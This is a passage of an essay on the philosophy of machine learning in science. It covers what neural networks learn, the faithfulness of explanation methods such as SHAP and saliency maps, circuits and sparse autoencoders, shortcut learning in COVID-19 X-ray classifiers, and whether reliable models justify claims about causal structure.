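Particle physics provides an example of the second. In 2014, Pierre Baldi and colleagues trained several kinds of model to distinguish simulated collisions that produce a hypothetical particle from ordinary ones. Physicists usually help such models by calculating informative quantities from the basic measurements, such as the mass of a particle that decayed before it could reach the detector. The simpler models did much worse without these quantities. The deep network did almost as well without them, which suggests that it had extracted the same information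 from the basic measurements.

The two dimensions are separate because researchers can investigate either one alone. In 2018, Spencer Chang and colleagues removed information about particular physical quantities from their data and observed how a network's performance dropped. In one test, the network could still partly do its task without information about a particle's mass. When they also removed a quantity related to the angles at which particles flew apart, its performance fell to chance. They could learn what the network relied on without knowing how its parameters had changed during training. In an earlier study, Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Naftali Tishby investigated the other dimension alone by measuring how the information in a network's layers changed during training, using patterns of dots that could have represented anything.

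Knowing what a network has learned is more useful for science than knowing the details of its training, because what it has learned can tell us about the phenomenon and not just the network. For example, a network may have learned the mass of a short-lived particle, which is a clue to the process that produced the tracks in the detector. The microbiologist first needs to find out whether her network has learned to recognise a chemical group or a position on the plate.

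Boge thinks simulations don't have this problem, because their designers start with an idea of the target, so the parameters usually have a meaning from the start. In the equation for a swinging weight on a spring, for example, one parameter represents friction and another the frequency of the swing. A network's designers usually don't assign such meanings to its parameters. Beisbart agrees that a network's parameters are hard to interpret in terms of the target, but thinks they could still contain explanatory information. He adds that finding such information inside a network is not enough, because the network must also use it to make its predictions.

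The physicists in these studies were working with well-understood simulated data and knew which quantities to look for. In a real search for new particles, a network might single out unusual collisions by a feature for which physicists have no concept yet. Boge worries that they would then have made a discovery they could not explain, possibly for a long time.

### Whether scientists must understand the model

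Philosophers disagree about how much of this knowledge scientists need. Henk de Regt and Michael Strevens hold that scientists can use a theory to understand a phenomenon only if they understand the theory itself. If the same is true of neural networks, their opacity is a serious obstacle. Räz and Beisbart defend such a requirement for neural networks against Sullivan. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) is closer to Sullivan's position. It argues from biomedical examples that scientists can gain insight by interpreting a model's behaviour even if its mechanism is not fully transparent, as long as they treat their interpretations as approximations and test them rigorously.

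These positions overlap, because Beisbart does not ask for complete transparency either. He wants a description of the network in terms of the target, which could leave out nearly everything about individual parameters. Interpreting a model's behaviour is one way to look for such a description. In Boge's terms, both sides can leave much of the *how* unexplained if researchers find out enough about the *what*.

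They can also agree that some claims can be justified without transparency. Juan Durán and Nico Formanek argue that extensive testing can justify trust in a model's outputs even if nobody can follow how the model produces them. In the forecaster's case, testing justifies the second premise, that the weather behaves as the network's function specifies, but she cannot learn from testing whether this premise contains a law or a cause.

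Scientists can sometimes learn about causes without looking inside a model. Benedikt Knüsel and Christoph Baumberger used a random forest, a model made of many decision trees, to study global warming. It reproduced the observed rise in temperature when they included the effect of human greenhouse gas emissions, but not when they left it out. Beisbart accepts that such comparisons can identify a partial cause if the model has the relationship right and no other relevant cause changes along with the one being studied. Checking these conditions requires knowledge of the climate more than of the model. The comparison also doesn't show how greenhouse gases warm the planet, which climate scientists already knew from physics.

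How much scientists need to understand about a network depends on what they use it for. To get an explanation from the network itself, they must understand at least part of what it does. If they only need a clue from it, they can know much less about it, but the explanation then has to come from elsewhere. In one approach Boge describes, researchers build a separate, explanatory model that matches the network's predictions. Physicists have begun to do this by comparing a network's decisions with quantities they already understand.

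### Larger models and mechanisms in cancer research

Extracting an explanation may become harder as networks improve. Ratti and López-Rubio (2018), in *Mechanistic Models and the Explanatory Limits of Machine Learning*, argue that a mechanistic model becomes less explanatory as it gains components, because biologists can turn a model into an explanation only if they can understand it. Carl Craver and Lindley Darden compare a mechanistic model to a recipe that biologists test by changing an experimental system according to its instructions and checking whether the expected result follows. If a model has thousands of interacting parts, nobody knows which ones to stimulate or block.

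Machine learning, by contrast, benefits from larger models. López-Rubio and Ratti, in *Data Science and Molecular Biology* (2021), illustrate this with the task of predicting tomorrow's temperature everywhere on Earth from today's weather station readings. A model that predicts the global average everywhere is stable but badly wrong at the poles, a kind of error called bias. A model that divides the Earth into 510,000 patches and averages the readings in each can capture local differences, but each patch has so few stations that a single odd reading can change its prediction a lot. This sensitivity to the data is called variance. More data reduces the variance, and detailed models become more accurate than simple ones. Researchers can then add input variables to improve the predictions further, which makes the models even larger.

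López-Rubio and Ratti conclude that prediction and mechanistic explanation trade off against each other. To see whether this happens in practice, they examined 43 publications from The Cancer Genome Atlas, a project that ran from 2005 to 2016 and combined large-scale sequencing of tumours with machine learning. Of its 31 main publications, six only measured mutations and associated them with types of cancer. Another ten also placed the mutated genes within known biological pathways. The remaining 15 attempted to sketch mechanisms, but used only a few of the genes and other entities they had linked to the disease.

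These numbers fit the argument but also suggest a limit to it. It may be impossible to turn a large model as a whole into a mechanism, but biologists do not always need the whole model. They can pick out a few of its associations and investigate those, as the 15 papers began to do. López-Rubio and Ratti allow that if a mutation in a well-known gene such as *KRAS* is correlated with a disease, biologists can propose a causal story and refine it in experiments. They would add, fairly, that the explanation then comes from the experiments and from what biologists already knew about the gene.

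*Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (Ratti, 2026) proposes two conditions for scientists' control over their tools, both of which come in degrees. *Tracking* requires that scientists can establish that a tool meets the standards of their discipline. *Tracing* requires that they can follow how the tool arrives at its results. Biologists have both kinds of control over the polymerase chain reaction, the standard method of copying DNA, because they can check each step against accepted benchmarks and explain how it led to the outcome.

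With a large cancer model, tracking fails if the goal is a mechanistic explanation, since nobody can tell how the relationships in the model correspond to the organisation of a cell. But if biologists only want to sort tumours into molecular classes, tracking succeeds, because they can compare the model's classes with clinical and laboratory measurements. Ratti uses this to argue against Humphreys, who feared that opaque systems would push humans out of the centre of science. He also points out that people choose the data, the goals and the measures of success. These choices give scientists some control over how reliable a model is and what it is good for, but biologists cannot learn from them why a tumour grows.

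Ratti also thinks that machine learning shapes the aims of a field that adopts it, because the field has to value what machine learning does well. Molecular biologists may therefore come to classify and predict more, and explain less, without having decided to. If so, they could find it harder to notice that an explanation is missing, because the model would be a success by the field's new standards.

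### Explanations with an opaque part

These conditions may seem too strict, because scientists have always explained things with tools they only partly understood. Gross develops this objection in *The Explanatory Role of Machine Learning in Molecular Biology* with a study of microRNAs. These short molecules attach to messenger RNA, which carries the instructions for making proteins, and cause the cell to break it down sooner.

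In 2019, Sean McGeary and colleagues measured how strongly six microRNAs bind to 262,144 short RNA sequences. They could not measure every microRNA, so they trained a neural network to predict the binding strengths for others. They fed the results into a second model, a set of equations describing how microRNAs attach to messenger RNA, detach from it and speed up its breakdown. The combined model predicted the effects on genes 50% better than the best existing method.

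The network is opaque, but Gross argues that it contributes to a mechanistic explanation. Every explanation stops somewhere, and biological explanations do not have to reach particle physics. Biologists would accept the equations as an explanation if all the binding strengths came from measurements, even though measuring a binding strength does not show why two molecules bind. It is hard to see why they should reject the same equations because a reliable network supplied some of the numbers.

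This is a good reply to the claim that scientists must choose between predicting and explaining, but it is less of a problem for Beisbart, who asks what a network provides by itself. In Gross's example, the explanation is in the equations, whose terms the researchers chose because they describe causes, and the network only fills in values.

Gross also suggests, more boldly, that the network might itself count as a new kind of theory. There are only finitely many possible pairings of microRNAs and binding sites, so a model could in principle predict all of them acceptably well. Networks that replace cloud physics in climate models lack this advantage and can fail at temperatures outside the range of their training data. However, covering every case does not amount to explaining it, since a table of every measured binding strength would also cover every case, and Gross agrees that such a table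 would not be a theory. He thinks a theory has to compress the measurements to some degree, but a compressed description can still lack a law, a cause or a mechanism.

Whether an explanation can contain an opaque part therefore depends on what it is meant to explain. A doctor studying why some infections clear faster than others could use the microbiologist's network to identify which compounds kill the bacteria. The microbiologist cannot use it this way because she wants to explain why those compounds kill the bacteria.

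## When a model explanation misdescribes the model

So far, the microbiologist has assumed that her heatmap describes her network correctly. This is hard to check because nobody has a correct account of the network to compare the heatmap with. Researchers therefore test explanation methods indirectly, and many popular methods have done badly in these tests.

### Computing an attribution or a heatmap

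SHAP adapts a rule that Lloyd Shapley devised in game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. Here the players are the features of an input and the payoff is the prediction. Suppose the network gives a score of 0.9 for killing bacteria to a compound that contains both the chemical group and a certain ring. The same compound scores 0.5 without the ring, 0.3 without the group, and 0.1 with neither. If we add the group first, the score rises by 0.4. If we add the ring first, adding the group then raises the score by 0.6. The group's Shapley value is the average of these, 0.5. The same calculation gives the ring 0.3, and the two values add up to 0.8, the difference between the score with both features and the score with neither.

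With *p* features, the value of feature *j* is

φ(*j*) = Σ [ |*S*|! (*p* − |*S*| − 1)! / *p*! ] × [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*j*}) − *v*(*S*) ]

where the sum runs over every set *S* of features that leaves out *j*. The term *v*(*S*) is the average prediction when the features in *S* keep their actual values and the others take values from reference data. (Versions of SHAP differ in whether these values have to fit the ones already fixed.) The fraction is the share of all orderings in which exactly the features in *S* come before *j*. The number of sets doubles with each extra feature, so software usually estimates the sum from a sample.

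A gradient heatmap needs much less computation. The network turns an input *x*, a list of numbers, into a score *S*(*x*). A computer applies the chain rule backwards through the layers to find ∂*S*/∂*x*ᵢ for every input number, which measures how fast the score changes with small changes in that number. The researcher colours each pixel or atom by the size of its gradient. For a linear model *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂, the gradient is (*w*₁, *w*₂).

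A feature that matters a lot can have a gradient close to zero, because a score near its maximum hardly responds to small changes. Integrated Gradients addresses this by moving in a straight line from a baseline input, such as a black image, to the actual one. For each feature, it averages the gradients along the way and multiplies the average by the feature's total change. Guided backpropagation instead changes the backward calculation, setting negative values to zero as they pass through certain units.

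### Heatmaps of networks that have learned nothing

If a heatmap shows what a network has learned, it should change when someone erases that learning. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in two ways in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. In one test, they replaced a trained image classifier's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the heatmaps before and after. In the other, they shuffled the training labels, trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them, and compared its heatmaps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

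Plain gradients and a method called GradCAM passed the test. The heatmaps from guided backpropagation, and from a variant that combines it with GradCAM, hardly changed when the weights became random. With Integrated Gradients, the signs of the values soon bore no relation to the original ones, but a person could still make out the bird in the picture. Adebayo and colleagues found that an ordinary edge detector, which uses no network at all, produced strikingly similar pictures. A heatmap can therefore look convincing just because it traces the outline of the object.

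A method that fails these tests is no use for finding out what a network has learned, but passing them is only weak evidence in its favour. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeated the tests with images that contained several objects, only one of which determined the label. Even guided backpropagation passed on these tasks. The tests can therefore miss a faulty method if the task doesn't expose its faults.

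Another common test is to remove the features that an explanation ranks highest. If the ranking is right, this should change the prediction more than removing features at random. But an image with grey patches, or a molecule with some of its atoms blanked out, may be unlike anything in the training data. The prediction may then change because the input is unusual as well as because information is missing. Researchers can avoid this by retraining the network without the features, but then they are testing a different network, which may have learned to get the same information from the remaining features.

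### Attributions that fit opposite behaviours

SHAP and Integrated Gradients became popular partly for their attractive mathematical properties. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proved that two of these properties cause a problem. A method is *complete* if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's prediction and its average prediction over a baseline, as 0.5 and 0.3 did above. It is *linear* if, whenever a model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature's attribution depends only on that feature's function.

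The theorem concerns someone who wants to know how a model responds when one feature changes within some range around its present value. For example, she may want to know whether the output goes up or down. The theorem has two further conditions. The baseline must include values outside that range, and the class of possible models must be rich enough to combine any behaviour inside the range with simple piecewise linear behaviour outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition. Bilodeau and colleagues then consider every possible rule for telling two behaviours apart from a complete and linear attribution alone. For every such rule,

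specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

where specificity and sensitivity are the rule's worst-case chances of being right about models with one behaviour and with the other. Tossing a coin achieves 0.5 on both, and no rule has a better trade-off.

The reason is easiest to see in a model *h* with a single feature. A complete method must give that feature an attribution of *h*(*x*) minus the average of *h* over the baseline. Suppose two models both output 0.5 at *x*, but one is rising there and the other is falling. We can change each model far from *x* so that both average 0.3 over the baseline. The feature then gets an attribution of 0.2 in both models, although they respond to it in opposite ways near *x*.

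Bilodeau and colleagues also tested the methods on eight standard datasets, five tabular and three of images, training ten networks on each. They used each method to infer whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every case. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did well on the images.

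Scientists do draw conclusions that the theorem shows to be unreliable. Ruishan Liu and colleagues used Shapley values to study who should be eligible for cancer trials. They interpreted values close to zero as meaning that a criterion had no effect on the hazard ratio, a measure of patients' survival. But a feature can have a Shapley value of zero even if the model is very sensitive to it.

These problems can arise even when SHAP calculates Shapley values correctly. A Shapley value is an average over many comparisons, and it misleads people who read it as the result of one of them. The theorem doesn't cover features that are only present or absent, like the microbiologist's group, but she can make the same mistake. The group's Shapley value is 0.5, whereas deleting the group from the full compound lowers the score by 0.6. To find out how deleting it changes the prediction, she can run the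 network on the edited compound.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend this direct approach and calculate how many model runs it takes. Suppose a model's output can't change faster than its input, and someone wants to know whether changing any of ten features by 5% can move the output by more than 1%. About 20,000 runs are enough to detect such an effect over 90% of the time without any false alarms.

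### Many circuits for one behaviour

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability hope to explain a network more accurately by intervening on its internal parts. Their main technique is activation patching, which *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes in three runs. In a language model, the first run might use the sentence "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", which the model should complete with "Mary". The second run uses an altered sentence that lacks the information needed for this answer. In the third, the researcher repeats one of these runs but replaces the activity of a single part with its activity from the other. The part is necessary if its altered value breaks the answer in the original run, and sufficient if its original value restores the answer in the altered run.

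Researchers assemble a circuit from the results of many such interventions. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) describes the usual standard, under which a circuit is faithful if the model's behaviour persists when everything outside the circuit is disabled. This is a stronger test than looking at pictures, but more than one circuit can pass it.

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) showed that many different explanations can fit the same network, using one small enough to search exhaustively. It had two hidden layers of three units each and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1 and otherwise 0. A network can compute XOR as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A", and an explanation should reveal which steps it takes. Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits that reproduced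 the network's behaviour perfectly. Each had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations in terms of logical steps, for a total of more than 45,000 explanations.

They also started from a candidate algorithm and searched for it inside the network. They tried two algorithms and found both, in 159 different places altogether, and both passed every intervention. Wider networks had even more explanations. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, but not to one.

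The problem also occurs in real language models. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched GPT-2 for a circuit that completes sentences like the one about Mary, then searched again with a penalty for reusing the same connections. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared only 96, or 4.1% of the total. Each circuit got every answer right with all other connections set to zero. Disabling either circuit while keeping the rest of the network reduced accuracy to about 46%, slightly below chance. Someone who had found only one circuit would therefore have had good reason to conclude that it was the model's only mechanism for the task.

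Bayat Makou and colleagues offer a less pessimistic interpretation of such results. They extracted 75 circuits for a sequence-copying task from five language models, using common words for some circuits and rare words for others. The circuits looked specialised for different kinds of words, but each also worked well on the words used to extract the others. In all but the smallest model, a core that most of the circuits shared achieved at least 99% of their performance. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they built small networks that used different parts for two rules, and the tests detected it. They conclude that the search for a circuit picks one of many interchangeable sets of connections that carry out the same computation.

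These findings are compatible, since Chen and colleagues deliberately made their circuits differ. Together they suggest that researchers should have more confidence in what a network computes than in any particular list of the connections that compute it. The XOR network is a reason for caution even about the computation, because its rival explanations disagreed about the steps involved.

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers should stop looking for one true way to divide a network into parts. Biologists study the same animal as organs, cells and molecules, and none of these descriptions is the only correct one. This is a good reason to accept several explanations at different levels or for different purposes. It doesn't help much with the XOR example, because Méloux and colleagues kept the level and the purpose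 fixed and still found explanations that contradict each other.

### Features that depend on the random seed

Circuits are easier to interpret if their parts have clear meanings, but single units in a network often respond to several unrelated things. Many researchers therefore use a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite the first one's internal activity as a sum of a few "features" from a very long list. They hope these features are the concepts the first network actually uses.

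In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders on the same language model and text, changing only their random starting values. For Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 features per autoencoder, only 30% of the features appeared in both versions. Many of the unshared features were easy to interpret, so a researcher with only one version would not have noticed that it lacked other features.

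Good scores on the usual tests don't show that a sparse autoencoder's features are real. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated artificial activity from 3,200 known features, some much more frequent than others. Three of four leading designs recovered only 7–9% of the features while accounting for 71% of the variation in the activity. The fourth recovered 43%. On real language models, the researchers compared ordinary autoencoders with versions in which they kept important parts at or near random values. The restricted versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for the ordinary ones, and did about equally well when used to edit what the model knew.

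Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, replaced the weights of language models with random numbers and found that the resulting features often scored about as well as those from trained models. The scores missed that features from random models mostly responded to one or a few particular words, while those from trained models became less tied to single words in later layers. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) compares such results to an experiment in which a standard analysis of brain scans found signs of social emotion in a dead salmon. The paper proposes treating explanations as statistical estimates, with stated uncertainty and explicit alternatives to test them against.

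Some of what autoencoders find does seem stable. According to *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), the features that reappear from one training run to the next carry most of the information the model needs for its predictions. The others can't be reproduced individually, but as a group they cover much the same part of the model's activity each time. *PhysSAE* (2026) reports something similar for networks trained to solve equations from physics. Features from different runs matched poorly, with an average similarity of about 0.35 on a scale where 1 is identical, but a measure of the localisation of causal effects stayed stable when the physics networks themselves were retrained. A physicist could therefore put some trust in that measure but should not name a single feature and look for it in nature.

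### Equally accurate models with different explanations

Even a perfectly faithful explanation describes only one model, and another model may predict just as well while using the inputs differently. For example, when two inputs are always equal, the linear model *ŷ* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ gives the same predictions on all the data for any weights that add up to 1.

| Weights | Prediction for inputs (1, 1) | Prediction for inputs (1, 0) | More important input |
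|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | The first |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | The second |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 0.5 | Neither |

Each ranking is correct about its own model. More data of the same kind can't show which model is right, because the models disagree only about cases like (1, 0), which never occur. The microbiologist would be in this position if every compound in her collection had both the group and the ring, or neither.

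Inputs in real data are rarely identical, but strong correlation is enough to make explanations unreliable. Marx, Park and colleagues (2023), in *But Are You Sure?*, simulated data in which two of three inputs had a correlation of 0.99. They knew the true model, so they could calculate each input's true importance. They then fit 100 models at a time and reported the range of their explanations, which is a natural way to express uncertainty. The ranges were meant to contain the true importance 95% of the time, but did so only 51% of the time.

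Models can therefore agree on a wrong answer even if nothing is wrong with the data. Marx and colleagues fitted these models with ridge regression, a method that penalises the squares of the weights. In the example with equal inputs, the penalty is 1 for weights of (1, 0) and 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 for (0.5, 0.5), so ridge regression splits the weight equally. If a scientist trained a hundred such models, the penalty would make them all rank the inputs equally, even if only the first one affects the outcome.

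### Explaining more than one model

One remedy is to explain the whole set of good models. In 2019, Jiayun Dong and Cynthia Rudin proposed calculating how important each variable could be across all models of a given type that predict nearly as well as the best one. The two equal inputs have a combined weight of 1, and the data don't determine how to divide it between them. Reporting this instead of a ranking shows the scientist what kind of new data she needs.

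Marx and colleagues construct sets that should contain the true model's explanation with a chosen probability. Their most cautious method keeps every model whose error is close enough to the smallest possible and reports the most extreme explanations among them. In the simulation, these intervals always contained the true value, but they were about four times as wide as those from two other methods, which contained it 95% and 96% of the time. The narrower methods require assumptions, made before seeing the data, about which models are likely. When Marx and colleagues deliberately made one of these assumptions wrong, one method's success rate fell to 75%. All the methods also assume that the true model is among the candidates.

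On real data, the width of the intervals can be informative. In a dataset on cars' fuel consumption, engine size, horsepower and weight were clearly important. In a protein dataset, the intervals overlapped so much that Marx and colleagues could say little about which features mattered more.

Another check is to compare explanations of the same model. Schuster and Boge (2025) propose two criteria in *How can we trust opaque systems?* *Explanation method robustness* requires a single method to give similar explanations for similar models or cases, and different explanations for different ones. *Explanatory robustness* requires several methods with the same goal to agree about the same model or case, and not to agree when applied to different ones. A method should meet the first criterion before its agreement with other methods counts as evidence. Guided backpropagation fails the first criterion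 because it gives a trained network and a random one almost the same heatmap.

Schuster and Boge accept that methods can meet both criteria and still be wrong. In proving the theorem on attributions, for example, Bilodeau and colleagues construct models for which every complete and linear method gives a feature the same value, whichever way the model responds to it. SHAP and Integrated Gradients would agree perfectly about such a model, but a user still wouldn't know whether raising the feature raises the output. Agreement is more convincing between methods that would fail in different ways, such as a heatmap and a direct edit of the input.

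### Simplification and deception

Rudin argues that explanations of black boxes must be wrong to some extent, because a completely accurate explanation would be as complicated as the model. She concludes that people should use interpretable models instead when the stakes are high. Will Fleisher replied in 2022 that this standard would also rule out much of science. Like Schelling's checkerboard, the ideal gas law misrepresents its target. It treats molecules as if they took up no space, but scientists still learn from it. Fleisher argues that we should think of explanation methods the same way. LIME approximates a network near one input with a simple linear model. The network isn't linear, but the approximation may still show which features most affect the output when that input changes slightly.

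This is a good answer to the objection that explanations are never completely accurate, but it doesn't justify every inaccurate explanation. In 2024, Sullivan proposed a framework for separating idealisations from deceptive explanations. It involves asking what an explanation is for and whether a method's distortions help or hinder that purpose. She found that leading feature attribution methods and counterfactual explanations are prone to failures of idealisation, and suggested ways to fix them.

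Physicists know what the ideal gas law leaves out and that it becomes inaccurate at high pressure, so they know when to stop using it. Users of explanation methods seldom know the limits of their methods this well. Bilodeau and colleagues found no way to tell in advance which attribution method would work on a given task without knowing a lot about the data and the model. LIME's straight line is a reasonable simplification for studying small changes, but not for finding out what happens when a whole chemical group disappears. If guided backpropagation's heatmap stays the same after the network has lost everything it learned, it is not even a simplification of the network's behaviour.

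## Why a reliable model and a faithful explanation do not establish structure

Suppose the microbiologist has overcome all these difficulties. Her network predicts well, and she has an explanation that describes it correctly. Oh and Jin argue that she would still not be justified in making a claim about how the phenomenon is structured, even if the network were perfectly reliable and the explanation perfectly faithful.

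### What the two standards leave out

A reliable network gives the microbiologist reason to believe its prediction that a new compound will kill bacteria, and a faithful explanation gives her reason to trust her description of the network. But she wants to say that the chemical group causes the antibacterial effect. Reliability and faithfulness do not establish this, because the network would be just as reliable and the explanation just as faithful if the same compounds killed bacteria by a different mechanism. This is true whether the explanation is a heatmap or a circuit.

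Researchers sometimes test a heatmap by comparing it with the features experts consider important. Oh and Jin point out that this works only if the model relies on the same features as the experts. When a heatmap of a chest X-ray highlights a corner of the image, the heatmap may be wrong, or the network may be using that corner.

### Networks that relied on marks on X-rays

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several groups reported that neural networks could detect the disease in chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, found that such networks relied heavily on shortcuts, and that some used the corners of the images. Shortcuts are features that predict the label in the available data but are not signs of the disease. Many groups had taken their positive and negative images from separate sources, so any consistent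 difference between the sources, such as the style of the lettering on the images, matched the diagnosis perfectly.

DeGrave and colleagues trained networks the same way on each of two datasets. One combined 112,120 negative images from an American hospital with 408 positive images from scientific publications and websites. The other seemed safer because all its images came from the Valencia region of Spain, with 96,270 negative ones from a single hospital and 1,596 positive ones from several. They tested each network on held-out images from its own dataset and on images from the other. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a network scores a randomly chosen positive image higher than a randomly chosen negative one, which is 0.5 for guessing.

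| Training data | AUC on the same dataset | AUC on the other dataset |
|---|---|---|
| American hospital and online sources | 0.992 | 0.76 |
| Valencia region | 0.995 | 0.70 |

When the networks trained on American and online images were tested on the Spanish images, their advantage over guessing fell by about half, from 0.492 to 0.26. Simpler models did no better. The drop remained when DeGrave and colleagues counted Spanish images as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 in them.

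To find the shortcuts, DeGrave and colleagues made heatmaps with a variant of Integrated Gradients that averages over many baselines. The heatmaps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but also arrows, the edges of the image, the outline of the heart and the markers that label the patient's left or right side. They then edited the images to check this. When they swapped the side markers between a positive and a negative image, the predicted odds of COVID-19 rose from about one in a million to about even for the negative image, and fell from about 22,000 to 1 to about 80 to 1 for the positive image. Hardly any of 1,000 random patches of the same size had as large an effect. In another negative image, they moved the patient's shoulders to the top corners, where they tended to appear in positive images. This multiplied the odds by about 700, although the prediction stayed negative.

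The heatmaps correctly showed that the networks relied on the markers. But they highlighted markers and lungs in the same way, so nobody could have learned from the heatmaps alone that the markers were irrelevant. DeGrave and colleagues could tell because they knew what radiologists look for and where the images came from. The microbiologist has less knowledge to check an explanation against, since she doesn't yet know which parts of a compound kill bacteria.

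Shortcuts are common in medical imaging. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) mentions pen marks on photographs of skin and the chest drains used to treat a collapsed lung. A network can learn to recognise the drain instead of the collapsed lung, and it performs worse when researchers leave out images with drains. More data does not necessarily solve the problem, according to *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs*.

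Researchers can also look for shortcuts in a dataset directly. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) describes networks that are each trained to separate positive from negative images using one particular shortcut. The networks for sharpness and contrast succeeded on COVIDx, an open dataset from computer scientists, but not on three datasets that medical professionals curated. This kind of test only covers shortcuts that someone has already thought of.

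### A shortcut that never fails

Testing a network in a new hospital exposes a shortcut only if the shortcut stops working there. DeGrave and colleagues found some shortcuts that would probably keep working. Networks they trained to recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam had an AUC of over 0.94 even on the other dataset. Differences in posture between positive and negative patients were also similar in both datasets. Shortcuts may therefore explain some of the performance that remained in the new hospitals. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of the networks' performance came from real signs of disease, although they did not measure how much of the half that remained was due to shortcuts.

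Oh and Jin consider what would happen if a shortcut held in every population researchers could test. Let A be a real sign of disease in the lungs and B a certain posture. Suppose researchers collect 10,000 images in which A and B always occur together, and train one model that uses A and another that uses B.

| Patients | Sign in the lungs (A) | Posture (B) | Diagnosis | Model that reads A | Model that reads B |
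|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | Yes | Yes | Sick | Sick | Sick |
| 5,000 | No | No | Healthy | Healthy | Healthy |
| 1 new patient | Yes | No | Sick | Sick | Healthy |

Both models are right about all 10,000 patients, and more data of the same kind can't separate them, as with the two equal inputs of the linear model. Only the new patient in the last row separates them. A faithful explanation would reveal which feature each model uses, but not which feature is part of the disease.

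The researchers won't find this patient by waiting, because A and B always occur together in the populations they can reach. Oh and Jin suggest two ways to create the missing case. Researchers could edit an image to add signs of disease without changing the posture, or they could find a ward where staff position every patient identically. Both methods require knowledge of the disease or the ward that researchers can't get from the model.

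Better data collection helps with some shortcuts but not all. According to Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, DeGrave and Janizek recommend that every hospital in a study contribute both positive and negative images. This would stop an image's source from revealing the diagnosis. But a model could still use posture as a shortcut if sick patients in every hospital hold themselves differently from other patients.

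### Two perfect predictors

In their last case, which involves no shortcut, Oh and Jin imagine two models that are right about every possible input, but only one has the same internal structure as the phenomenon.

Suppose a staircase lamp has a switch at each end of the stairs and is on when exactly one switch is up (XOR). In the usual wiring, two wires run between the switches. One completes the circuit when only the bottom switch is up, and the other when only the top switch is up. A model that computes "bottom without top, or top without bottom" has the same structure as this wiring, while one that computes "either, but not both" has a different structure. Both models correctly predict whether the lamp is on for all four combinations of switch positions, and a researcher could explain both faithfully.

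Someone who assumed that the wiring had the same structure as her model would be right with one model and wrong with the other. Her evidence would be equally good in both cases, because both models are perfectly reliable and both explanations perfectly faithful. Oh and Jin conclude that even if she were right, she would be right by luck and so would not know how the lamp is wired. They add that machine learning models normally track their targets through structures of their own.

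The case leaves the mechanism open but settles some causal questions. Both models correctly predict what flipping a switch will do, and on an interventionist account this is causal knowledge. Oh and Jin define structure to include counterfactual organisation, so their conclusion is too strong when people can change the inputs. A network that was right about every possible compound would also be right about the compound without the chemical group. The microbiologist could use it to learn what removing the group would do, but not how the group works. In practice, she cannot know that a network is right about every compound.

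Even a perfect network for reading X-rays would tell us less about causes, because an X-ray is an effect of the patient's condition, and editing the image would not change that condition.

### Reliability as a source of justification

Reliabilists hold that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs, even if the believer can't explain the process. People can trust their eyesight, for example, without knowing any optics. Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, extends this idea to algorithms as computational reliabilism. On this view, someone is justified in believing an algorithm's output if and only if a reliable algorithm produced it. An algorithm is reliable if it has a propensity to produce true outputs most of the time, and a good track record alone does not establish this.

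Durán describes three types of indicator that users can rely on instead of inspecting the algorithm's inner workings:

- **Technical performance**, such as accuracy, error rates and validation against new data.
- **Scientific practice**, meaning how well the developers have built scientific knowledge into the algorithm, including theories, laws and causal structures.
- **Social construction of reliability**, through debate, testing and replication in research communities.

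Oh and Jin accept reliabilism for predictions. They deny that a network's reliability also justifies the microbiologist in claiming a mechanism, because a reliable network could have reached the same prediction in a completely different way.

Durán doesn't think accuracy is enough either. His example is a network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained in 2016 on more than 1,850 identity photographs to tell criminals from other people by their faces. It had an AUC of 0.954. When Wu and Zhang retrained it with randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, which they took as evidence against overfitting. They then announced a "law of normality for faces of non-criminals". Durán objects that who counts as a criminal depends on laws and social conditions, which the network didn't take into account. Ptolemy's astronomy also predicted accurately, as Durán noted in *Machine learning, justification,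 and computational reliabilism* (2023), but it misrepresented how the planets move.

Durán therefore means more by reliability than Oh and Jin do. If developers have built well-supported causal knowledge into an algorithm, its users already have some of the outside premises that Oh and Jin require. The two positions are compatible, but Durán's does not show that an algorithm's success is enough to establish structure, because the causal knowledge doesn't come from that success.

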